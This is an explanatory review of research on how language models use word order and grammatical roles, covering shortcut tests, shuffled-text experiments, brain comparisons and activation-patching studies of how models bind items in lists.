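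All the sentences say only that one thing is associated with another, so that the wording doesn't reveal whether the answer should be a country, an occupation or a genre. Apart from the name in the sentence, the pattern is the only clue to the kind of answer required, which makes the shortcut hard to avoid. The experiment shows that models of all three sizes readily learn such a link, but not that they would rely on it over the wording of a clear question.

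Shaib and colleagues then tested finished models on sentiment classification and on inference. For sentiment, they report the following scores when synonyms replaced some of the words in the prompt:

| Model | In-domain | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Shaib and colleagues counted a prompt as in-domain if the model had answered its original wording correctly, and as cross-domain if it had not. A model is likely to do better on rewordings of prompts it got right, even without any link between pattern and domain. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data in question. They did not test reasoning models.

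### Structure is not yet meaning

A model can follow the right grammatical rule without representing what a sentence says. In Qin and colleagues' question experiments, the models had a vocabulary of only 72 words, and a small artificial grammar generated the sentences. Forming the right question required finding the main auxiliary, but it did not require representing what "unicorn" means or who did what to whom. Success on this test is therefore evidence that a model is sensitive to sentence structure, but not that it represents meaning.

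A model may also pass by learning frequent patterns one at a time. Qin and colleagues observed this when the copied statements had fewer than five distinct grammatical structures. These models applied the structural rule to structures they had seen but failed on new ones. Models given at least 50 structures reliably learned a general rule. Both sets of models would score well on a test that used only familiar structures.

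HANS comes closer to testing meaning, because entailment depends on what the sentences mean. Its passive sentences directly test whether a model can track who did the action when the wording changes. But McCoy and colleagues found that a model can learn to handle even these by matching patterns. They added HANS-like pairs to the training data again, this time leaving out some templates, and tested BERT on the missing ones.

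| Non-entailed template left out of training | BERT before | BERT after |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 100% |
| Subject followed by a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 25% | 97% |
| Object followed by a clause such as "who the tourists saw" | 18% | 84% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 39% | 8% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% |

The first three rows show real transfer, since BERT had not trained on those templates. The results on passives depended on which kind the training data contained. When it contained only entailed passives, BERT got all the non-entailed ones wrong. When it contained only non-entailed passives, BERT got all the entailed ones wrong, although it had scored 100% on them before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the second case BERT may have learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis, a rule based on grammatical form that ignores who did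 what to whom.

The extra training also helped on a separate set of sentences that compare two things, where word overlap again gives the wrong answer. BERT's score rose from 28% to 73% on short sentences but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. BERT had learned something broader than the HANS templates but still far from general.

A model may still rely on shortcuts when it is given a sentence's meaning explicitly. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) examines models that receive a graph of who did what instead of the sentence. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their parts, so a model could learn to compare the parts and ignore how the graph connects them.

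Good scores on ordinary inference tests are weaker evidence still. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how much of their lead over chance models keep on such tests when all the nouns or all the verbs are missing. These are the results for MNLI:

| Model | Accuracy on complete sentences | Lead kept without nouns | Lead kept without verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 64% |
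| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 50% |

Chance is 33% with three possible answers, so GPT-4o still scored the equivalent of about 60% without nouns. A sentence without nouns rarely shows who did what to whom, so much of the success on MNLI must come from other cues. On ANLI, a test designed to defeat strong models, the three models kept only 23% to 26% of their lead over chance without nouns. Harder tests therefore leave less room for such cues, although the models still kept 47% to 64% of their lead without verbs.

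## Models that ignore word order

BERT's bag-of-words errors on the HANS test are consistent with the view that weak models ignore word order and stronger ones are more sensitive to it, which is the opposite of the popular account.

### The shuffling experiments

The best-known evidence for this account dates from 2020 and 2021, when several research groups shuffled the words in sentences. In *Out of Order* (2020), Pham and colleagues examined BERT-based models trained on the tasks in GLUE, a standard set of language tests that includes recognising paraphrases, drawing inferences and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The models scored better than people on GLUE.

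MIT Technology Review's *Jumbled-up sentences show that AIs still don't really understand language* reports that 75% to 90% of the models' answers stayed the same after the words in a sentence were shuffled. The only exception was a grammar-checking task. On a yes-or-no task, a random answer would match the original half the time, so 75% is less extreme than it sounds.

In one example, the models correctly judged that "Does marijuana cause cancer?" and "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" have the same meaning. They were even more certain of a match when the words of the second question were scrambled, for example into "You smoking cancer how marijuana lung can give?" They also matched "Does marijuana cause cancer?" with "Does cancer cause marijuana?" This last pair is the clearest evidence that the models ignore word order, because both questions are grammatical and only the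 order of their words distinguishes them.

In 2021, Sinha and colleagues pretrained masked language models on shuffled text. These models, which include BERT, learn by filling in hidden words. According to *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), the resulting quality was comparable or improved. One likely reason is that a shuffled sentence still shows which words occur together. A model can learn from such text that "doctor" and "patient" are related, though not which of them usually treats the other.

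### Tasks that do not need word order

The models may have ignored word order because the benchmarks did not require it. A review that contains "boring" and "badly acted" is probably unfavourable in any order, so a person could also classify it from the shuffled words. MIT Technology Review makes the same point about GLUE and reports that the problem may be easy to fix. When Pham and colleagues trained a model on a task that depends on word order, such as spotting grammatical errors, the model also improved on other tasks.

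An experiment with small networks separates the effect of the task from that of the architecture. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of network, two of them transformers, on lists of up to six letters. Some networks had to copy, reverse or interleave the list, which requires knowing the order of the letters. Others had to sort the letters alphabetically, which can be done without knowing their original order.

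The researchers then replaced each network's internal vectors with vectors from a formula that recorded only which letters were present. The networks for copying, reversing and interleaving did badly with these replacements, while the sorting networks still did reasonably well. The same architectures can therefore track order or largely ignore it, depending on what the task requires. Most of the sorting networks did even better with a formula that included position, so they had kept some order information they did not need.

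A second objection is that shuffled sentences are unlike ordinary training text. A model might use word order when processing normal sentences but rely on the individual words when the order makes no sense. People, too, can read some words with scrambled letters. Unchanged answers to shuffled questions are therefore weak evidence about how a model processes normal ones.

The objection also applies when shuffling does lower a model's accuracy. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) points out that scrambling a sentence removes its word order and also makes it ill-formed, so any drop in accuracy reflects both. Swapping two nouns, as in the question about cancer and marijuana, largely avoids the problem because the sentence stays grammatical.

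### Newer tests with scrambled text

The same 2026 study tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R, two models that fill in hidden words in many languages. On the study's balanced sets of intact sentences, they got 44.3% and 32.5% of the hidden words right. Fully scrambling the sentences brought both scores close to zero in every language, including Russian, where word endings often show who did what to whom and could have made up for the lost order.

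Multilingual BERT is closely related to the models whose GLUE answers hardly changed, so BERT-type models do not ignore word order in general. They use it heavily to predict words, their pretraining task, but can still ignore it on a classification task that rarely requires it. Both models are small by current standards, which counts against the idea that small models treat text only as a bag of words.

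*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked large language models to put scrambled expressions back in order. The results below show how often they succeeded, grouped by how many pairs of neighbours the scrambling left together. The paper also asked each model to explain the expression in its normal order, to check whether the model knew it.

| Explanation of the normal expression | No neighbours kept | One pair kept | Two pairs kept |
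|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 18.4% | 28.8% | 40.2% |
| Poor | 4.8% | 7.6% | 13.1% |

A system that ignored the order of its input items would do equally well in all three columns. The models did not, so they evidently used what was left of the original order. But they usually failed even on expressions they could explain well, so they were far from able to rebuild the order from the items alone.

Another way to test sensitivity to word order is to look at the models' internal vectors. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) used representational similarity analysis, which measures how similar each pair of sentences is inside each of two models, then correlates the two lists of similarities. If the same pairs are similar in both models, the correlation is high, even if the models' vectors have different lengths.

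The correlation was 0.47 when both models received intact sentences. It was 0.44 when one received paraphrases, 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences, and 0.21 when one received lists of words. Nearly half of the agreement remains when one model receives the words without their original order, and the rest depends on how the words are arranged.

Word order had more effect in deeper layers. In the first layer, scrambled sentences matched the intact ones almost as well as the intact ones matched each other, and better than paraphrases did. In deeper layers, paraphrases moved closer to the intact sentences and ended up closer than the scrambled ones. Within one pass through a large model, the vectors therefore start out close to a bag of words and reflect sentence structure only later. This is compatible with Urrutia and colleagues' finding that attention in early layers tends to be positional,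 since positional attention is one way word order can enter the vectors.

### Swapping who did what to whom

Role-swap studies compare sentences such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran two such experiments on four large language models. People judged how similar two sentences were by who did what to whom. The models' overall vectors instead reflected whether the sentences had similar syntax.

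Denning and colleagues found little evidence that any subset of the models' hidden units represented who did what to whom. Some attention heads, however, captured this information reliably and independently of syntax. The researchers conclude that the models can extract the information, but that it influences their representations less than it influences human judgments.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025, revised May 2026) extended the comparison to the human brain in *When word order matters*. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. Each set started from a sentence such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added details or replaced a word, and others swapped roles, as in "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 918 of these, both sentences come from the same set and share most of their words.

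Thirty people read the sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a higher resolution than the usual hospital scanner. Most of them saw every sentence four times. In an online study, nearly 500 other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning.

The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to compare these data with several ways of representing a sentence. The simplest method averages fixed word vectors, so it ignores word order. The news site Infobae counts eight transformers in the study, but the main comparison averages the results for five that the researchers had named in advance. Another method describes the sentence as a graph of relations. A hybrid method makes a separate vector for each role and compares matching roles across two sentences, such as the doer in each.

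These are the correlations for the 918 pairs within sets. The brain data come from the language network, a group of regions that respond mainly to language.

| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer sentence vectors | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vector for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

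A negative correlation means that pairs with more similar vectors tended to evoke less similar brain activity. The average of word vectors did worst because it gives swapped sentences nearly the same vector, whereas the brain responds to them differently. The transformers did better, but their similarity scores for swapped pairs were still higher than people's. Across all 5,778 pairs, the methods differed much less in how well they matched brain activity, because the words alone distinguish most of those sentences.

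The brain correlations are hard to interpret on their own. For pairs within sets, people's ratings barely correlated with brain activity, although people plainly understand who brought what to whom. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain part of this, since the raters compared sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. A correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that a system does not represent roles. When compared with the ratings, which are more reliable, the transformer vectors came much closer to the hybrid method than to the average of word vectors.

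The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly to rate the similarity of each pair. Its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's ratings on the pairs within sets, higher than those of any other method. GPT-4 was not one of the five transformers in the average, so part of its advantage may come from being a stronger model. Even so, its ratings accounted for role swaps far better than one would expect from the transformer vectors. The hybrid method also used GPT-4, to label the roles in each sentence.

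Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, presents the study as evidence that brains track roles in ways language models do not. Fodor and colleagues conclude more narrowly that the models do not combine words and roles into a single sentence representation the way the brain does. They emphasise that their results do not show a failure to represent roles.

### Words stored with their roles

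The study that tested networks on lists of letters also looked for roles inside large language models. Its authors worked at Yale, Johns Hopkins, New York University and Microsoft, and two of them, McCoy and Linzen, had helped to create HANS. They asked whether a simple formula could reproduce a model's vectors from pairs of words and roles, such as "dog" with the role of subject. With f for the vector of a word and r for the vector of its role, the formula is

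E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, a table of each number in f multiplied by each number in r. The tables for all the pairs in a sentence are summed into one table. W and b, which are the same for every sentence, turn this table into a vector of the length the model uses.

As in the earlier examples, "dog" is (2, 1) and "man" is (0, 1). The verb has the same role in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so this example leaves it out. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the table for "dog bites man" has the columns (2, 1) and (0, 1), and the table for "man bites dog" has the same columns in reverse order. Without the roles, the two words would add up to (2, 2) in both sentences. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) returns the first column, which is the subject.

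McCoy and colleagues first applied the formula to seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B. They used the vector at the full stop, where a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. The test had three steps:

- They trained a separate network, a decoder, to reconstruct the sentence from this vector alone.
- They chose a set of roles and fitted the word vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula came as close as possible to the model's own vectors.
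- They gave the formula's vectors to the decoder in place of the model's and counted how often it still produced the exact sentence.

The decoder was always right on sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", both with the original vectors and with the substitutes. Any noun could be the subject or the object, so a bag of words would not have been enough.

More complex sentences made it possible to distinguish word order from grammar. Roles that recorded each word's position from both ends of the sentence worked much better than grammatical roles, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The vector at the full stop therefore seems to store mainly word order. Because the decoder was a new network, the test shows that the information is present, but not that the language model uses it.

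The researchers tested for use in a single model, GPT-OSS 20B, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They replaced its vectors at every layer for every part of the prompt that varied, then let the model answer by itself. Average accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task. The version that worked best assumed that each token's vector holds the token itself and all earlier ones, each with a task-specific role, such as "adjective of the object".

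If a substitution succeeds, the formula captures enough information for the model to perform the task. The formula may contain more than the model does, because a richer set of roles can reproduce a simpler one. For the grammar tasks, roles based on word order worked nearly as well as grammatical roles, so the substitution alone does not show which kind GPT-OSS uses.

Edits to part of a vector give stronger evidence. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the formula's term for "polite" describing the object and added its term for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving a single adjective succeeded in 98.0% of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2%. The average was 90.3% over all 31 kinds of edit, including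 some that replaced a word or number without moving anything.

These edits could still have worked by changing only a word's place in the sentence. To rule this out, the researchers used pairs of edits that make the same move in linear terms:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian |
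| The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian |

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical roles differ. If only the place mattered, the edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the mismatched edit worked in at most 7% of cases, compared with at least 94% for the matching edit. With relative clauses, the mismatched edit worked in up to 61% of cases, so the difference was less clear. GPT-OSS uses rotary encoding instead of position vectors, so it must have learned to store these roles during training.

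The roles are grammatical and don't fully capture meaning. The sentences in the editing tests were active, so the subject was always the doer. A meaning-based representation would also have to give "dog" the same role in the passive "the man is bitten by the dog", where "dog" is no longer the subject. The attention heads that Denning and colleagues found come closer to this, because they tracked the doer independently of syntax.

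### Why a similarity score can hide roles

The sentence vectors in the brain study changed too little when words swapped roles, yet GPT-OSS stores and uses roles. Both findings can be true because a similarity score compares whole vectors, and a model can use a difference that makes up only a small part of them.

In the example with "dog" and "man", changing the subject role to (1, 0.2) and the object role to (1, −0.2) makes the two roles nearly alike. The table for "dog bites man" then has the columns (2, 2) and (0.4, 0), and the table for "man bites dog" has (2, 2) and (−0.4, 0). The first column contains the words that the sentences share, and the much smaller second column contains the difference in roles.

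| Vectors for subject and object | Cosine similarity of the two sentences | Subject recovered from "dog bites man" | Subject recovered from "man bites dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.33 | dog | man |
| (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | 0.96 | dog | man |

In the second row, multiplying the table by (0.5, 2.5) returns exactly (2, 1) for the first sentence and (0, 1) for the second. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the general rule that reading out a role requires a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's. Such a vector exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, even if they are very similar. A later transformer layer can learn to do the same multiplication.

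In real models, a few very large dimensions can also dominate cosine similarity while having little effect on the model's behaviour. This is unlikely to explain Fodor and colleagues' result, because they rescaled every dimension before comparing sentences and got similar results with another measure of distance. More likely, information about words is spread over many dimensions and outweighs information about roles.

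Roles may also be hard to capture when a method condenses a sentence into a single vector. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the vectors of the word they wanted to change, replacing it with another word worked almost as well as before, but moving it to another role worked much less often. In GPT-OSS, a word's identity is therefore encoded mostly at its own token, while its role also depends on the vectors of other tokens.

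Llama is the closest match between the models tested in the two studies. In the brain study, Llama 3's vectors from about the fifth layer onwards correlated negatively with brain activity on the pairs within sets. In the other study, a decoder could reconstruct every simple sentence, with subject and object in the right places, from the full-stop vectors of Llama 3.1 8B. The versions and the sentences differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a model's vectors can hold precise information about roles without resembling brain activity.

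Similarity scores measure how much roles contribute to the vector as a whole, a decoder shows whether role information is present, and edits show whether the model's answers depend on it. Murphy (2026) points out in *No country for old linguists* that a match between a model and the brain can narrow down the possible mechanisms but cannot identify one. Likewise, a poor match does not show that a model has no mechanism for tracking who did what to whom.

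## How large models find an item by its place or by its content

A model that keeps words and roles separate still has to find the right word to answer a question. Take the prompt "The hat is in box C, the pen is in box B. Which box is the hat in?" Grammar and general knowledge favour neither box, so the model has to connect "hat" with "C" using the prompt alone. It could do this by place, matching the first item to the first box. It could also do it by content, finding the box that the text pairs with "hat". Both methods give C, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used.

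Researchers call this connection "binding" and study it mainly with activation patching. They copy the vector at a chosen token and layer from a run on one prompt into a run on another, then let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the prompts are designed so that different vector contents would produce different answers, the new answer shows what the copied vector contained.

### A label for each pair

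Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. They found that LLaMA 30B marks each pair with a binding identifier, which it adds to the vectors of both the name and the country. With f for the vector of a word and b for the identifier of pair k,

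vector at name k = f(name) + b₁(k)

vector at country k = f(country) + b₂(k)

Researchers used 500 sample texts to estimate the difference between the identifiers of the first and second pairs. Adding this difference to one country's representation and subtracting it from the other's should make the model pair Alice with Thailand. The table gives the model's accuracy, counting the original pairing as correct.

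| Identifiers exchanged | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets restored the original pairing, as the formula predicts. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The exchange worked better in larger LLaMA and Pythia models.

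A binding identifier depends on a pair's place in the list but not on the token positions of its words. Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary encoding so that the two names, or the two countries, appeared to swap positions while their vectors stayed the same, and the model's answers hardly changed. The model therefore finds the answer by matching identifiers. Although an identifier depends on place in the list, this matching is closer to content-based attention than to positional attention under the definitions of Urrutia and colleagues, because a score that depends on an identifier moves with the vector that contains it.

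Models do not use such identifiers for every task. When a prompt listed the options of a multiple-choice question before the question, a 13-billion-parameter model stored each option directly with its letter.

### Ordering identifiers and lookbacks

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for the part of the vector that records the order. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in boxes and found a direction in its middle layers along which the vectors for the boxes line up from first to last. They call a box's position along this direction its ordering identifier.

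Moving a vector along the scale changes the model's answer. In one list, the boxes contained coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the question asked what was in the first box. When the researchers moved that box's vector by one to six equal steps, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It gave "map" twice and skipped "coat". Dai and colleagues explain that each place covers a range on a continuous scale, so a step can stay within the same range or skip the next one.

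Filler such as "I will find out that" was put before the list to separate a box's place in the list from its token position. A box's value on the scale correlated strongly with its place in the list and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama 3 70B uses ordering identifiers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model takes two steps, which they call lookbacks:

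- The binding lookback finds the place. The vector at each drink contains copies of the ordering identifiers of its character and its container. The question provides "second character" and "second container", attention matches these with the copies at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink".
- The answer lookback finds the word. Attention matches "second drink" with the ordering identifier at "coffee" and retrieves the word itself.

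The evidence comes from a second story in which Carla comes first and her cup contains tea. Prakash and colleagues took the final token's vector from the model's run on this story and copied it into the run on the original. When they copied it at a layer between 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer is the wrong answer to both stories, but it is the first drink in the original, so the vector must have contained the drink's place and not yet the word itself. When they copied it after layer 56, the answer became "tea".

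Retrieval by place still needs content, because the model has to recognise "Carla" and "cup" in the question before it can look up their places. It is also not a shortcut, since it gives the right answer for any order of the list. But these stories had only two drinks, one at each end of the list. Dai and colleagues used longer lists, and the edits moved the answer less precisely in those.

### Three ways to retrieve an item

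Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of items, a group being an object and its box, for example. They found that place alone could not explain the answers and proposed two further ways of retrieving an item. They describe each of the three as a causal model, a small program in which a single stored value determines the answer. For "Which box is the hat in?", the three programs work as follows:

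| Kind of retrieval | Stored value | How the program finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Place 1, where the hat is in the list | Returns the box in that place |
| Lexical | "Hat", the item in the question | Returns the box paired with that item |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "C", the answer itself | Returns that box if it occurs in the text |

The causal mask makes reflexive retrieval useful, even though it seems circular for the model to need a pointer to the answer in order to find the answer. In "The hat is in box C", the vector at "C" can contain "hat", which comes earlier, so lexical retrieval can find the box. The reverse question, "What is in box C?", is harder because the mask blocks information from later words, so the vector at "hat" cannot contain "C". A search for an item marked with "C" would therefore not find "hat".

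The model gets around this in two steps. While reading the list, it stores a pointer to "hat" in the vector at "C". When it reaches the "C" in the question, it retrieves this pointer from the earlier "C" and copies it to the last token, where it uses the pointer to find "hat".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this account in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between selected tokens. For questions like "What is in box C?", accuracy fell to 6% when, in layers 8 to 12, they stopped the box in the question from attending to its earlier mention and the token after that mention. For questions like "Which box is the hat in?", accuracy was still 90% when they stopped the object in the question from attending to any item in the list, in every layer. Lexical retrieval needs only the word "hat", which is already in the question.

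### A worked example

The three programs give the same answer to an ordinary question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for which the programs give different answers after patching. This is one of their examples:

| Place | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bottle is in box C | The bottle is in box Q |
| 2 | The pen is in box A | The ball is in box A |
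| 3 | The ball is in box Q | The pen is in box C |
| 4 | The rock is in box N | The rock is in box N |
| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |
| Correct answer | N | C |

Researchers copy the last token's vector from the run on the second prompt into the run on the original prompt. The vector can carry three clues from the second prompt: the third place, the word "pen" and a pointer to C. The model still searches the original list.

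| Answer after patching | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Q | Positional: Q is the third box in the original list |
| A | Lexical: the pen is in A in the original list |
| C | Reflexive: the pointer leads to C, which is the bottle's box in the original list |
| N | No effect: the model still gives the original answer |
| Any other box | None of the three |

The last outcome matters only in longer lists. With 20 boxes, 16 answers fit neither the original prompt nor any of the three programs.

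The answer C is ambiguous because it is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To rule this out, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used second prompts whose answer did not occur in the original prompt, as if the pen had been in box Z. The model did not give the new answer when they patched at their chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The later result shows that the model can name an item that is missing from the text. At the chosen layer, the vector therefore contained a pointer, which matched nothing in the original list.

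### Where position is reliable and where it blurs

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did the boxes task and a task about musicians ("John performed rock music on the piano"), where the answer can be the person, the genre or the instrument. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did eight other tasks, on topics from chemistry experiments to Python dictionaries.

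In lists of 20, positional retrieval determined nearly all the answers when the patched vector pointed to the first or last place. When the vector pointed to the middle of the list, positional retrieval accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and lexical and reflexive retrieval became much more common. All nine models showed this pattern.

The content-based method that took over depended on the requested item's place in its group. The models mainly used reflexive retrieval for the first item, such as the musician, and lexical retrieval for the last, such as the instrument. They used both for the middle item. One would expect this pattern given the causal mask.

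Many of the remaining answers in the middle of the list were near misses. For example, if the patched vector pointed to place 10, the model might give the item in place 9 or 11. The 20% figure includes only exact matches, so it understates the influence of position.

The blur is already present in the model's vectors. A classifier could easily use them to tell the first and last groups apart, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt had found something similar when they set the binding identifiers of two pairs themselves. When the two identifiers were close together, accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing.

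A longer list also makes a longer text, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with filler sentences until every prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. Using 12 different phrasings, such as "was left in box" or "ended up in box", made no difference.

As the filler text between the groups grew very long, lexical retrieval became weaker, and exact positional answers and near misses became slightly more common. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the first group was still easy to find by position, but positional information about the rest of the first half of the list had almost disappeared.

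### A formula that combines the three

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three programs in one formula. Let p, l and r be the places that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to. The score of the item in place i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Lexical and reflexive retrieval therefore each raise the score of a single item, while positional retrieval raises the scores of the item at p and its neighbours. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

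To illustrate the effect of the width σ with made-up numbers, let w_pos be 10 and leave out the other two terms. With σ = 0.5, the item in place p is about 1,000 times as likely as the one next to it. With σ = 3, it is only 7% more likely, so the formula predicts many near misses. The curve fitted for the middle item of a group was narrow at the start of the list, wider in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

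The data came from Gemma 2 2B on the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 150 patched runs. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and kept 15% for testing. The scores below measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| Version of the formula | First item in group | Middle item | Last item |
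|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Lexical and reflexive terms only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact place only, with no blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper mainly compares the full formula, which averages 0.95, with exact place, the earlier view, which averages 0.44. This comparison understates how useful position is. Exact place does worse than equal probabilities because it rules out every nearby position. Allowing for blur raises its average to about 0.76, and only the remaining improvement, to 0.95, requires content. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the blurred positional term alone scored 0.78 to 0.86 on the same task.

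The 0.95 measures how closely the formula fits averages over many runs, not the share of individual answers it predicts. The fit is close for such a simple formula, which leaves out some interactions that the researchers observed. For example, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional one weaker when the two signals pointed to nearby places.

### A proportion instead of a choice

A single trained model therefore uses both place and content, and the balance changes from one question to the next. Enouen and Galhotra applied the same method to Gemma 2 2B and pooled the results over every place in the list and 29 kinds of question. After patching, 26% of the answers were positional, 17% lexical and 24% reflexive. Another 31% fitted none of the three, and in 2% of cases the patch had no effect. The balance in Gemma 2 2B depends on the list as well as the question. Enouen and Galhotra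 also compared 22 models and found that the balance differs between them, partly because of their positional encoding. In the solvable model of Cui and colleagues, by contrast, the best solution uses only position or only content.

These percentages describe what happens when the signals conflict. In an ordinary prompt, all the signals point to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer the two shared. A positional share of 26% therefore does not mean that the model answers 26% of ordinary questions by position.

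Urrutia and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B and found mostly content-based attention for questions about the first line of a list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found mostly positional retrieval. These results seem to disagree, but the swap test of Urrutia and colleagues measures only whether attention moves with the text. A model that uses ordering identifiers looks up the new place of the line it needs, so its attention follows that line. This attention counts as content-based, even though the model retrieves the answer by its place in the list.

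### Limits of the method

The results depend on which layer Enouen and Galhotra patch. If the layer is too late, the vector already contains the answer to the second prompt, and they would wrongly count it as reflexive retrieval. They therefore use the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. In Gemma 3 4B, they found a clear change between layers 23 and 24, so this layer was easy to identify. In Gemma 4 2B, the answer began to appear just after layer 24 but was not fully present until layer 30, so they chose layer 24 to be safe.

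The choice of which tokens to patch also matters, because a model may store the same information in more than one place. Enouen and Galhotra patched four tokens near the end of the prompt in each of the 22 models. Gemma 4 12B still gave its original answer in 40% of cases, so the percentages for that model describe only part of its behaviour.

The share of answers that fit none of the three programs ranged from 6.5% in Gemma 4 12B to 43% in Qwen 3 1.7B. Many of these answers are probably near misses, but some could come from a way of retrieving items that nobody has described yet. Leaving them out of a comparison can make a model seem more dependent on content than it is.

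The prompts are also much simpler than ordinary text. Every group has the same structure, no item occurs twice in a list, and the filler sentences contain nothing the model needs to track. In a story, a hat might move from one box to another, or "it" might refer to the hat. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the vectors that encode these connections still changes the model's answers after the text is shuffled.

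Lexical retrieval matches "hat" in the question with "hat" in the list and returns the box stored with it, which doesn't require understanding the text. In these prompts, the text always places the object in the box, so the model would give the same answers if it only recorded which object and box appeared together. A test of meaning would have to include sentences such as "The hat is not in box C". The ordering identifiers don't depend on meaning either. When Dai and colleagues rewrote their lists so that the text no longer put the objects in the boxes, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E", the identifiers of each object and the box at the same position in the list still largely matched.

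## Whether larger models rely less on position inside

When position and content point to different items, Gemma 2 2B sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. Enouen and Galhotra measured this balance in 22 open models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters. In most of the model families, larger models follow position more often, not less, and the type of positional encoding predicts the balance better than size does. The threshold in the solvable model of Cui and colleagues depends on the amount of data per embedding dimension, not the number of parameters, so the model offers little guidance on the effect of size.

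### The positional ratio by size

Each model answered 29 kinds of question about lists of 20 groups, with 1,000 pairs of prompts for each kind. Enouen and Galhotra pooled the answers after patching and calculated

positional ratio = positional answers / (lexical answers + reflexive answers)

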